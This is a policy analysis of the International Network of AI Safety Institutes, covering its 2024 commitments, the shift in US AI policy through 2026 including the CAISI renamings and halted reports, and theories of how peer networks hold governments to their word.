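# The international network of AI safety institutes after the 2025 change in US policy: could it hold its members to their commitments?

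## What did the network's members agree to in San Francisco?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and develop methods for testing them. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024, with the United States as first chair. A new American government then shifted the country's AI policy from safety towards innovation and national security. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Whether the other members could hold the United States, or anyone else, to their commitments depends first on what they all agreed to.

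### Institutes, evaluations and soft law

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that gives a government its own technical experts on the most advanced AI. It does research, tests models and writes guidance. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that governments rarely give one office all three jobs, and that they did so here because AI is developing quickly and many questions remain open. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea had announced plans by that autumn.

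Testing a model usually means evaluating it. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, define evaluations as empirical assessments of how an AI system behaves, and what it can do, on relevant risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. In practice the testers give the model a set of tasks, score its answers against a key or an expert's judgement, and treat the score as evidence of what the model could do for a user. They may also attack its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests. In the week of the launch the American and British institutes shared preliminary findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US company Anthropic had let them test before release. TIME reported that they had examined its biological, cyber and software abilities and found that they could routinely get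 round its safeguards.

Developers grant such access voluntarily, and the science of testing AI systems was still new. Adan and colleagues judged that evaluators could not yet tell whether a system might act autonomously in unexpected ways, or how well test results would carry over to the real world. Those gaps gave the institutes a reason to pool their work.

Two terms for cooperation between states fit the AI network a little loosely. Soft law means agreed rules that states expect one another to follow although the rules have no legal force, but the network's texts contain few rules. A transgovernmental network is regular cooperation among agencies of different states, without a treaty and largely without foreign ministries, but the US State Department co-hosted the AI network's launch.

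The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital and supervision. The standards have no legal force, but national supervisors have followed many of them through repeated changes of government, so the committee's record is a natural test of what an informal network of agencies can do.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed it. They expressed a “shared ambition” to develop an international network and said their cooperation “may include” sharing information about models, monitoring harms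 and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations.

British officials described the deal to the press in firmer language than the leaders had used. They wrote in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that the agreement “has committed nations” to launching a network, and that the work “will include” sharing information about models. The leaders had written “may” instead of “will”, and had added “as appropriate” to the item on sharing information.

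Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced on the same day that her department would convene the institutes in the San Francisco area later that year. Her plan appears in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute. By September, Kenya had joined the list of participants, and Germany and Italy would now take part only through the EU. The invitation in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) was to each member's institute “or equivalent government-backed scientific office”. The looser wording was necessary because France, Kenya and Australia had not yet announced an institute.

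The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was absent. In its fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, NIST called the event a "technical-level working meeting" and named the US institute as inaugural chair, without stating how long the chair would serve or what it could decide. Officials met AI developers, academics and civil society groups over two days and worked on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), model testing and risk assessment. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks earlier, and TIME noted that nobody yet knew what his victory would mean for the American institute.

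### The mission statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a mission statement of about a page, dated 21 November. The parties to it are the institutes and offices, whose “leadership” came together “to collaborate as Network Members”. They rank below the parties to the Seoul statement, which was made by heads of government and the EU. The head of a technical office can promise her own staff's time, but not that her government will keep the office open, fund it or leave its tasks unchanged. The American institute faced this risk because Congress had not authorised it by law. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to do so before the end of the year.

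The members describe themselves as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and "suggest solutions". That description does not include imposing requirements on companies or states. It suits the British and American institutes well but the EU AI Office less well because, as CSIS pointed out, the office had the legal task of preparing codes of practice for developers of the largest models by 2 May 2025. The office kept that task separate from its work in the network, and the mission statement contains no reference to it.

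The network is to be “a forum”. Its members “aim to facilitate” a common technical understanding of risks and ways to reduce them, to support the adoption of principles and practices that work across borders. They also “intend to encourage” a general understanding of, and approach to, AI safety worldwide. They list four priority areas, each with a plan and a qualification.

| Area | What the members plan | Qualifying words |
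|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the scientific community; share the most relevant results | “as appropriate” |
| Testing | Work towards common best practices; this could involve joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations | “may include”, “as appropriate” |
| Guidance | Facilitate shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests | “where appropriate” |
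| Inclusion | Engage countries and partners in all regions by sharing information and technical tools | “where appropriate” |

The mission statement uses weak verbs throughout. On testing, the members "plan to work towards building" common practices, which is weaker than planning to build or adopt them. The words "commit", "agree" and "shall" never occur. The closest the statement comes to a pledge is its closing sentence, in which the members are "dedicated to collaborating broadly with partners". Jackson (2024), in the trade press article *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, nevertheless wrote that the statement "commits" the members to collaborate in the four areas, much as British officials had described the Seoul text in stronger terms than it used.

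The phrase that would most limit the network's ability to hold a member to its word is in the sentence before the list, where the members say they intend to prioritise the four areas “in line with our mandates”. An institute's mandate comes from its own government. If a new government rewrites the mandate, the institute's undertaking to the other members shrinks or changes with it, and the others have no inconsistency to complain about.

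Adan and colleagues set out decent reasons for the caution before the meeting. A company might hesitate to let one institute test its model if the results would go to nine others. Some results bear on national security, such as how much a model could help with a cyberattack, and governments might not want to share those with every member. With an unqualified duty to share, the institutes could have lost the voluntary access their testing depended on. The words "as appropriate" protected that access, but they also let each member decide for itself what it had to share.

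### The joint statement on risk assessment

The word “committed” does occur in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The EU AI Office coordinated the drafting with the United Kingdom, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The members set out six qualities that an assessment of an advanced AI system should have:

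- *Actionable*: it should lead directly to measures that reduce risk, for example by comparing an estimated risk with a threshold that the assessors set in advance.
- *Transparent*: assessors should disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow.
- *Comprehensive*: it should use several methods and cover a broad range of harms, including those from use at scale.
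- *Multistakeholder*: assessors should consult companies, academics, civil society and government, and draw on several disciplines.
- *Iterative*: assessors should repeat it at regular intervals, before release as well as afterwards.
- *Reproducible*: assessors should document their work well enough for an independent evaluator to replicate it.

Some of these qualities could have served as a standard for the institutes themselves, since an outsider can check whether an institute published its method, or whether it assessed a model before release and again later. But the members committed “the Network” to building on the six qualities, and Adan and colleagues had described the network weeks earlier as a gathering of entities rather than an entity in its own right. Two sentences later, the members add that they each “retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt” risk assessments in line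 with international and domestic frameworks, so an institute could ignore all six qualities without breaching the text.

### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already worked together between October and November 2024, when they tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B with input from the other members. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), their experts met weekly and wanted to learn about testing procedure rather than about Llama. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and accepted that these were probably too easy to reveal much about a strong model.

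The most instructive result came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the British and 96.4% for the Americans. The three teams then shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

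On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to catch models inventing answers, the gap was wider and no bug explained it. The institutes scored the model by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of its answers that are right) and R is recall (the share of right answers that it finds). The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two had used basic prompts. Both choices are defensible, because a basic prompt shows what an ordinary user might get and a tuned one comes closer to what the model can do.

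Only the Americans ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Because the worked examples were all in English, the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

So three competent teams, using one public model and public questions, at first differed by more than nine points on a single test. Until the institutes agree on prompts, limits and scoring in advance, no member can use another's result to check its own, let alone as a standard. They discussed remedies such as registering experiment designs beforehand and agreeing how to report negative results, but the account of the exercise contains no decision to adopt either. Because the model was open, no developer had to grant permission and no government had to show the others anything confidential.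 The exercise was therefore a fair test of method, but it did not test the members' willingness to share sensitive findings, which is the harder problem.

### The money

According to NIST, the members and several private funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and impersonation for fraud. The United States designated $3.8 million for that fiscal year through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for a broader programme on safe AI in partner countries that included work on synthetic content. Australia's national science agency was investing A$2.2 million (US$1.42 million) a year, and South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. Among private donors, the Knight Foundation offered $3 million, the Omidyar Network offered $250,000, and the AI Safety Fund, a joint effort of AI developers and philanthropies,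 offered $1 million.

These items total $11.27 million with one year of the Korean money and $16.67 million with all four, so the headline figure evidently counted only one year. Three governments supplied about $7 million of it. The other seven members pledged nothing in this announcement. There was no common fund, since each donor would spend its money through its own channels.

The money was meant to serve a joint research agenda, which the members outlined at the launch. Australia and Canada, as co-leads, published it in July 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). In that version the members state that the agenda “is not binding on Network members”, who decide their own priorities. Nine members are listed as supporters, but the United States, which had chaired the launch, is not.

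### What a member could be seen to breach

The funding pledges come closest to promises that a government could be seen to break, because each specified a payer, an amount and a period. Anyone with access to South Korea's budget could see if it stopped paying after two years, and the American pledge for one fiscal year could be checked the same way. But each pledge was a single government's announcement about its own spending, outside the mission statement.

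A member could also stay away from meetings, decline to sign a joint document, or drop safety from its institute's aims or name. The other members would see this and could object that it fits poorly with the mission statement, in which members “aim to advance AI safety”. But it would not be a breach, because the statement does not require members to attend, sign or keep a name.

Most of what the members planned could lapse without anyone being able to prove it. An institute could test a powerful model and keep the findings to itself, because the text let it judge whether sharing was appropriate. It could skip joint exercises for a year, because the text said only that the work “may include” them. It could also replace its method of risk assessment with one that its new government preferred, since it kept the flexibility to adapt. If the government closed the institute altogether, the party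 to the mission statement would no longer exist, and the government itself had never been a party.

### What the texts leave out

Neither the mission statement nor the joint statement sets a deadline, and the mission statement's only reference to timing is the phrase "as a first step". Jackson reported that the institutes "will have to demonstrate their progress" by the Paris summit in February 2025, but neither text includes that requirement. NIST's fact sheet mentions only a plan to discuss priorities and a roadmap for the period up to Paris. Before the meeting, CSIS had urged the members to agree on specific deliverables and timelines.

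The network has no secretariat either. NIST stated that the members would discuss “governance, structure, and meeting cadence” at the convening, but the following day's mission statement covers none of these. Adan and colleagues had proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for others. This would have given the network staff whose job was to keep it going, though one of the two likely permanent members would have depended on the US government.

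The text agreed in San Francisco was weaker on reporting than the one agreed in Seoul. At Seoul, the leaders had intended to coordinate their efforts to “report progress”, without naming a date or a recipient. The institutes “affirm” the Seoul Statement in their opening paragraph, but their own four areas include no report by a member on what it has done. They do plan to share research results, but these inform other members about AI models, and an institute could share them faithfully while neglecting everything else.

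There is also no peer review, in which the other members examine one member's conduct against an agreed standard and publish what they find. Three institutes did read one another's code during the joint testing on GSM8K, but they were checking a measurement, and the members had no agreed standard of conduct.

The members also set no rules on notice of withdrawal, suspension or expulsion, and the fact sheet's reference to “initial members” came without a procedure for admitting new ones. Adan and colleagues had observed that the network lacked formal procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions. They saw an advantage in this, because members could still shape the structure freely, and they saw a risk that formal tiers might leave some countries disappointed with their rank. But they also thought that a more formal structure would strengthen members' sense of responsibility towards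 the network. Without one, a government could leave unannounced by having its institute stop answering invitations, and no one in the network was responsible for asking why.

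## What changed in United States policy from 2025?

The American institute took its mandate from the executive branch, and Donald Trump began to change that mandate on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The revocation was one of dozens of items in Executive Order 14148, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

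Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to “sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance” to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In section 5, he told his advisers on science and technology, on AI and crypto, and on national security to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

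The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute or the network. But the review covered the institute, because the Biden administration had set it up under the order that Trump revoked. Congress had never authorised the institute, so no statute of its own limited what the reviewers could do to it. The four areas in the San Francisco mission statement stayed the same that week, but the basis of the American undertaking changed, because the members had promised to pursue those areas only “in line with our mandates”.

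Trump argued that American leadership came from free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and that Biden's policies got in their way. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's order an “attempt to paralyze this industry”. He also wanted AI systems “free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas”, but this complaint was about their content and had little to do with the network's work on testing.

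The new policy first showed internationally at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, and nobody from the AI Safety Institute attended, according to a Reuters report cited in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute had chaired the network's launch in San Francisco, where members had planned to discuss a roadmap for the months up to Paris. However, none of the San Francisco texts required members to attend a summit.

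### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute kept its name until June 2025. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited a source who had seen an early draft of the announcement. In that draft, the new centre kept "safety" in its name and had largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead.

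Lutnick gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that “censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security” and that standards of this kind would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had no power to impose rules on developers, so the charge makes more sense as a warning about what government testing could become, at home or abroad, than as a description of the institute. Lutnick also said that the government still needed to understand what AI systems could do and where they were vulnerable, and most of CAISI's six tasks follow from that.

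| CAISI's task | San Francisco plan it touches | Effect on that plan |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines on AI security with the rest of NIST and help industry write voluntary standards | Guidance | The work continues, mainly with American industry |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Testing | The work continues, with a focus on “demonstrable risks” such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
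| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Research, testing | Adds a competitive purpose that the members had not agreed on |
| Look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Testing | Adds a counter-intelligence purpose |
| Develop methods and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Testing | Makes some findings harder to share abroad |
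| Represent US interests against foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Guidance | Pulls against the aim of shared approaches |

The last task matters most for the network. CAISI is to “guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments”. The EU AI Office has regulatory duties, and the leading developers are mostly American, so CAISI's staff had instructions to resist part of another member's work.

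Cooperation is still possible. The EU office kept its regulatory work out of the network, and even the goal of dominating international standards is compatible with a common method of testing, if the other members are willing to adopt the American one. That goal also gave CAISI a reason to keep attending, since it could hardly influence standards without taking part. But this was a different reason from the one in San Francisco, where the members aimed at a shared understanding of risk. CAISI's only instruction about foreign governments was to defend American interests against them.

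The six tasks no longer include helping less advanced countries with information and tools, which is the subject of the network's fourth area, or cooperating with other institutes. The narrower list of risks also fits poorly with the broad range of harms in the joint statement on risk assessment.

Observers disagreed about how much the conversion mattered. FedScoop, a trade outlet that covers federal technology, wrote that the centre's primary role “appears to be more or less the same”. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move away from reducing long-term risk and towards speed and global competitiveness.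 The following year's record on domestic testing supports the first two readings. Carvao's reading fits the international work better, because the instructions there did change direction.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the plan that Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025, six months after Executive Order 14179. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the epigraph, Trump calls “unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance” a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote that the administration treated AI supremacy over China as a foundation of national security.

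*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, noted that the plan's security provisions range from protecting supply chains to countering adversaries in international bodies. The White House (2025) quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio's hope that “the world continues to run on American technology”. On this view, other countries gain by adopting American systems and the United States gains influence over how they use AI, so a foreign regulator who slows adoption harms both. The position is coherent, but it leaves open what an ally should do when it has doubts about an American system, which is the situation joint testing was meant to help with.

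The plan was open to testing. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out its section on government evaluations of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for praise. In that section, the administration accepted that such systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including through cyberattacks. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that takes AI risk seriously, so his approval is decent evidence that much of the earlier concern about that risk had survived.

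The plan also affected a smaller body, the AI Safety Consortium, which NIST had set up in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could advise on measurement. In May 2026 NIST dropped “safety” from the consortium's name, as the plan had recommended, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The roughly 280 members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. But the six new task groups still include one on chemical and biological security and another on risks and impacts. NIST therefore kept the structure for the outside consultation that the San Francisco statement recommended, although it had published too little about the consortium's meetings for outsiders to tell what the consortium had achieved.

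### Testing continued on renegotiated terms

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had partnerships with the centre dating from the Biden years. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Its staff could test models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do related research.

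Developers often gave testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which required considerable trust from the companies. Testers could then measure what a model can do for someone who has got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 list had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

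By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is the best evidence for the administration's claim that it had kept the useful part of the institute. But the figure is NIST's own, and it combines evaluations made under Biden with those made under Trump, so it cannot show whether testing sped up or slowed down after January 2025.

The domestic part of the mission statement's plan for testing therefore survived, but the new terms made sharing harder. A government will seldom give nine other members a finding from a classified facility where intelligence staff were present. The San Francisco text allowed governments to withhold such findings, since members were to share “as appropriate”.

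### The end of published reports

CAISI's public work shrank within weeks of the May announcement. White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished a new executive order on model testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026. After Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, though CAISI continued testing internally. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

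In its defence, the administration said that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI agenda and working closely together. By then, models able to carry out cyberattacks had unsettled its hands-off approach. There is a serious argument for letting security officials decide what to publish about such models, because a detailed account of what a model can break also helps attackers. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing role because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, worried that too much testing by anyone would slow deployment. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities.

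Publication did not stop all at once. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone could download. The testers judged it probably the most capable model of that kind at its release. They rated its overall ability equal to that of an American model from seven months earlier, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. In late November this was still the assessment shown under news on the centre's web page. The report served CAISI's task of measuring foreign competition and embarrassed no American developer, which may be why it was published.

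In August, the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that followed from the new order, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Also in August, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

Of all the American changes, this one bore most directly on the San Francisco texts, because transparency was among the six qualities in the joint statement. Public reports were also the simplest way to inform the other members, because nobody had to negotiate access to them. CAISI has a separate memorandum of understanding with the British institute on sharing research and testing, but members without such an arrangement lose more when the reports stop. The United States could still cite the joint statement's exception for safety.

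### A second new name and a shorter line to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say “super intelligence” instead of “artificial intelligence”. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page attributes the change to the technology's rapid advance. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a second renaming that changed nothing the members had agreed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with “SI” in place of “AI” and a couple of trivial edits. The Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

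The change in who supervises the centre may matter more, though there is less evidence for it. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Reuters had not yet obtained comment from either.

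The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November two unnamed former officials described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that findings could be altered or removed to suit the technology industry, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that officials were not explaining decisions with major consequences for the public. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

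The network's members described themselves in San Francisco as "technical organisations", and such organisations can persuade one another with test results. That works less well if the American representative must first clear a position with the president's staff. CAISI also lacked stable leadership. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that two directors left between April and July 2026 and that the head of NIST took over as acting director.

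### Money and other forums

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer of 2026, gives about $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding. It also had more than three times the staff. For comparison, NIST put $20 million into two centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure in December 2025.

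A small budget limits what the United States can bring to joint work. Transformer observed that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI contributed less, but it may have reported its findings privately. House members were working on a bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. The legal role could matter more for the network than the money, because a president cannot undo a statute by executive order.

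Meanwhile the administration put effort into its own forums. In December 2025 the State Department, which had co-hosted the San Francisco launch, started Pax Silica, a group of countries that consult on the AI supply chain. The Korea Herald counted 24 members at its second summit, held in Washington in June 2026, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all founding members of the testing network. They discussed semiconductors and innovation-friendly regulation, agreed on priorities that included energy, critical minerals and skilled workers, and adopted a joint statement. Pax Silica does not test models, so it does not replace the network, but it gives those governments another place to deal with the United States on AI, where the United States sets an agenda closer to its own policy.

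Since October 2025, the Commerce Department has also run the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American hardware, software and models to foreign buyers. Its National AI Center opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to help companies with those sales (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*).

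## When does a network hold a government to its commitments?

CAISI kept testing American models under a president who had revoked the order behind the old institute. This is weak evidence that the network works, because Lutnick had his own reasons for wanting the tests, and they would probably have continued if the network had never existed.

People who call a network durable may therefore have quite different things in mind:

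- *Meeting*: the members still convene.
- *Purpose*: the aims they agreed on have not changed.
- *Performance*: the members do what they agreed to do.
- *Anchoring*: a member does what it agreed to do although its new government would rather not, and the network is the reason.

CAISI's testing is performance, at least of the loose plans made in San Francisco, but it is not anchoring.

Meetings are the easiest of these to count, but governments can keep holding them for years after the work has stopped. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, sorted 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013. She called an organisation alive if it was active and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and their shared language and history. If its members met but traded less than predicted, she called it a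 zombie. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The cut-off is crude, because two countries may trade little for reasons that a secretariat cannot change. Even so, her cases include governments that met regularly without removing the barriers to trade. Those in Central America went through three names for their integration schemes, and those in Central Asia went through five in about twenty years.

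An organisation that changes its name can also take on new work. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes how its members kept meeting after the aid had wound down, accomplished less and less, and failed to agree on a European free trade area. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took up data collection, country reviews and development assistance. Gray argues that the idle years were useful because the meetings gave governments a place to negotiate a new role. But by then no Marshall Plan commitments remained, so the organisation survived without holding governments to their original promises.

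The network may not survive. According to *Death of international organizations*, more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. Gray's figure of 10% is lower at least partly because she studied a shorter period and only economic bodies with a secretariat. The AI network has no secretariat, so it falls outside her sample.

### Cooperation after the leading state steps back

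Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, gave the best-known argument that an international arrangement can survive after the dominant state that built it loses interest. He studied what he called regimes, the rules and expectations that governments settle on in some area of policy. *After Hegemony* argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can go on fostering cooperation even when conditions have become too unfavorable to start them.

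In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane gave an economic explanation of why governments want regimes. He wrote that they want them partly because regimes make agreements easier to reach, since members know more about one another and need not start each negotiation from nothing. If a regime supplies good information, its members come to want more of it, and this keeps the regime going. He named contacts between agencies as one channel for this information.

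Keohane's argument that cooperation is still possible after hegemony is a good reason to think that Britain, Japan and the others would carry on without American leadership, but a weaker reason to think that they could bring the United States back into line. He was writing about a country that had lost power. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled his view that the United States could no longer make and enforce the rules of the world economy, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to pay for leadership. In AI, the United States still had the leading developers in 2025, but its aims had changed. The network was also young. When Trump took office, two months after the San Francisco launch, the members had completed only one joint test, so they had little pooled information to lose.

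Research on formal exits gives the remaining members some hope too. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly*, by Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that the departure of a region's dominant state can lead to reform, to countries rejoining, or to greater resilience, although other kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organisation's death. The paper studies organisations that a state can formally leave. When a government only sends fewer people and shares less, there is no formal departure for the other members to rally around.

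### How peers could hold a government

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American lawyer, made the most ambitious claims for what peers can do. In *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004), she argued that networks of regulators, judges and legislators could govern much of the world's business without a world government. She acknowledged that nobody could support her claims systematically and that she was generalising from clusters of examples. Much of what she wrote on enforcing common standards describes what networks could do if officials built them for that purpose. She had been even more optimistic in 1996, when, as she later recalled in strategy+business, she described these networks as “a kind of panacea”.

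*Shared expertise* is the mildest of the mechanisms. Officials learn a method from their counterparts, find that it works and write it into their own procedures, and a new minister inherits it without noticing. Slaughter drew here on the law professor Kal Raustiala, who studied networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators and found that strong agencies export their rules to weaker ones through training and technical help. The US securities regulator, for example, trained hundreds of foreign officials a year and generally asked partner agencies that lacked its powers to seek legislation. In Raustiala's account, the more regulatory power one agency has, the more the others converge on its model. This mechanism can hold small members to a large member's methods, but it does little to bind the large member. Even a persuaded official can use only the powers her government leaves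 her.

*Reputation among peers* influences people who expect to meet again. Slaughter called networks "bearers of reputation" because members learn how the others behave and can attach consequences to it. She drew on studies of sheep farmers, diamond merchants and sumo wrestlers, who enforce rules without courts in small groups whose members know one another and can shut out a cheat. Regulators have weaker penalties. A merchant can take his business elsewhere, but a bank supervisor cannot choose another country's supervisor, so the usual penalty is embarrassment. It falls on the official who attends the meetings, who may well have argued against the minister's decision.

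Once peers publish a review, it can embarrass the minister as well. Slaughter's example is the environmental commission that Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their trade agreement. A private group can complain that one of the three is not enforcing its own environmental laws. If the staff find the complaint credible and the three environment ministers vote to go ahead, the staff compile a factual record. They cannot rule that anyone broke the law, but the ministers can vote to publish the record, which campaigners can then use in their own countries. Slaughter thought it too early to say how well this worked. One weakness is that the accused government has a vote.

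*Market penalties* can hold a government to its commitments without pressure from its peers. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), the governor of Iran's central bank adopted international banking standards to convince foreigners that Iranian banks were soundly regulated, so that the banks could deal with international lenders again. Iran had no part in writing those standards. In AI testing, it is hard to name a buyer or lender who would turn a country away because its institute had stopped publishing evaluations.

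A network can also offer benefits that a member loses on leaving, such as information, access and status. Slaughter doubted that governments would expel one another, because they respect sovereignty and fear retaliation. She thought suspension was better than expulsion, since an expelled member has nothing left to lose, and that control over admission gave a network more influence than either. Governments do care about admission. The finance ministers' group now called the G20 began with 22 members and grew to 33 because countries insisted on joining, before its members cut it back. But a benefit holds a government to a standard only if breaking the standard puts the benefit at risk. If a member can stop sharing its own results and still receive everyone else's, the value of membership gives it no reason to keep sharing.

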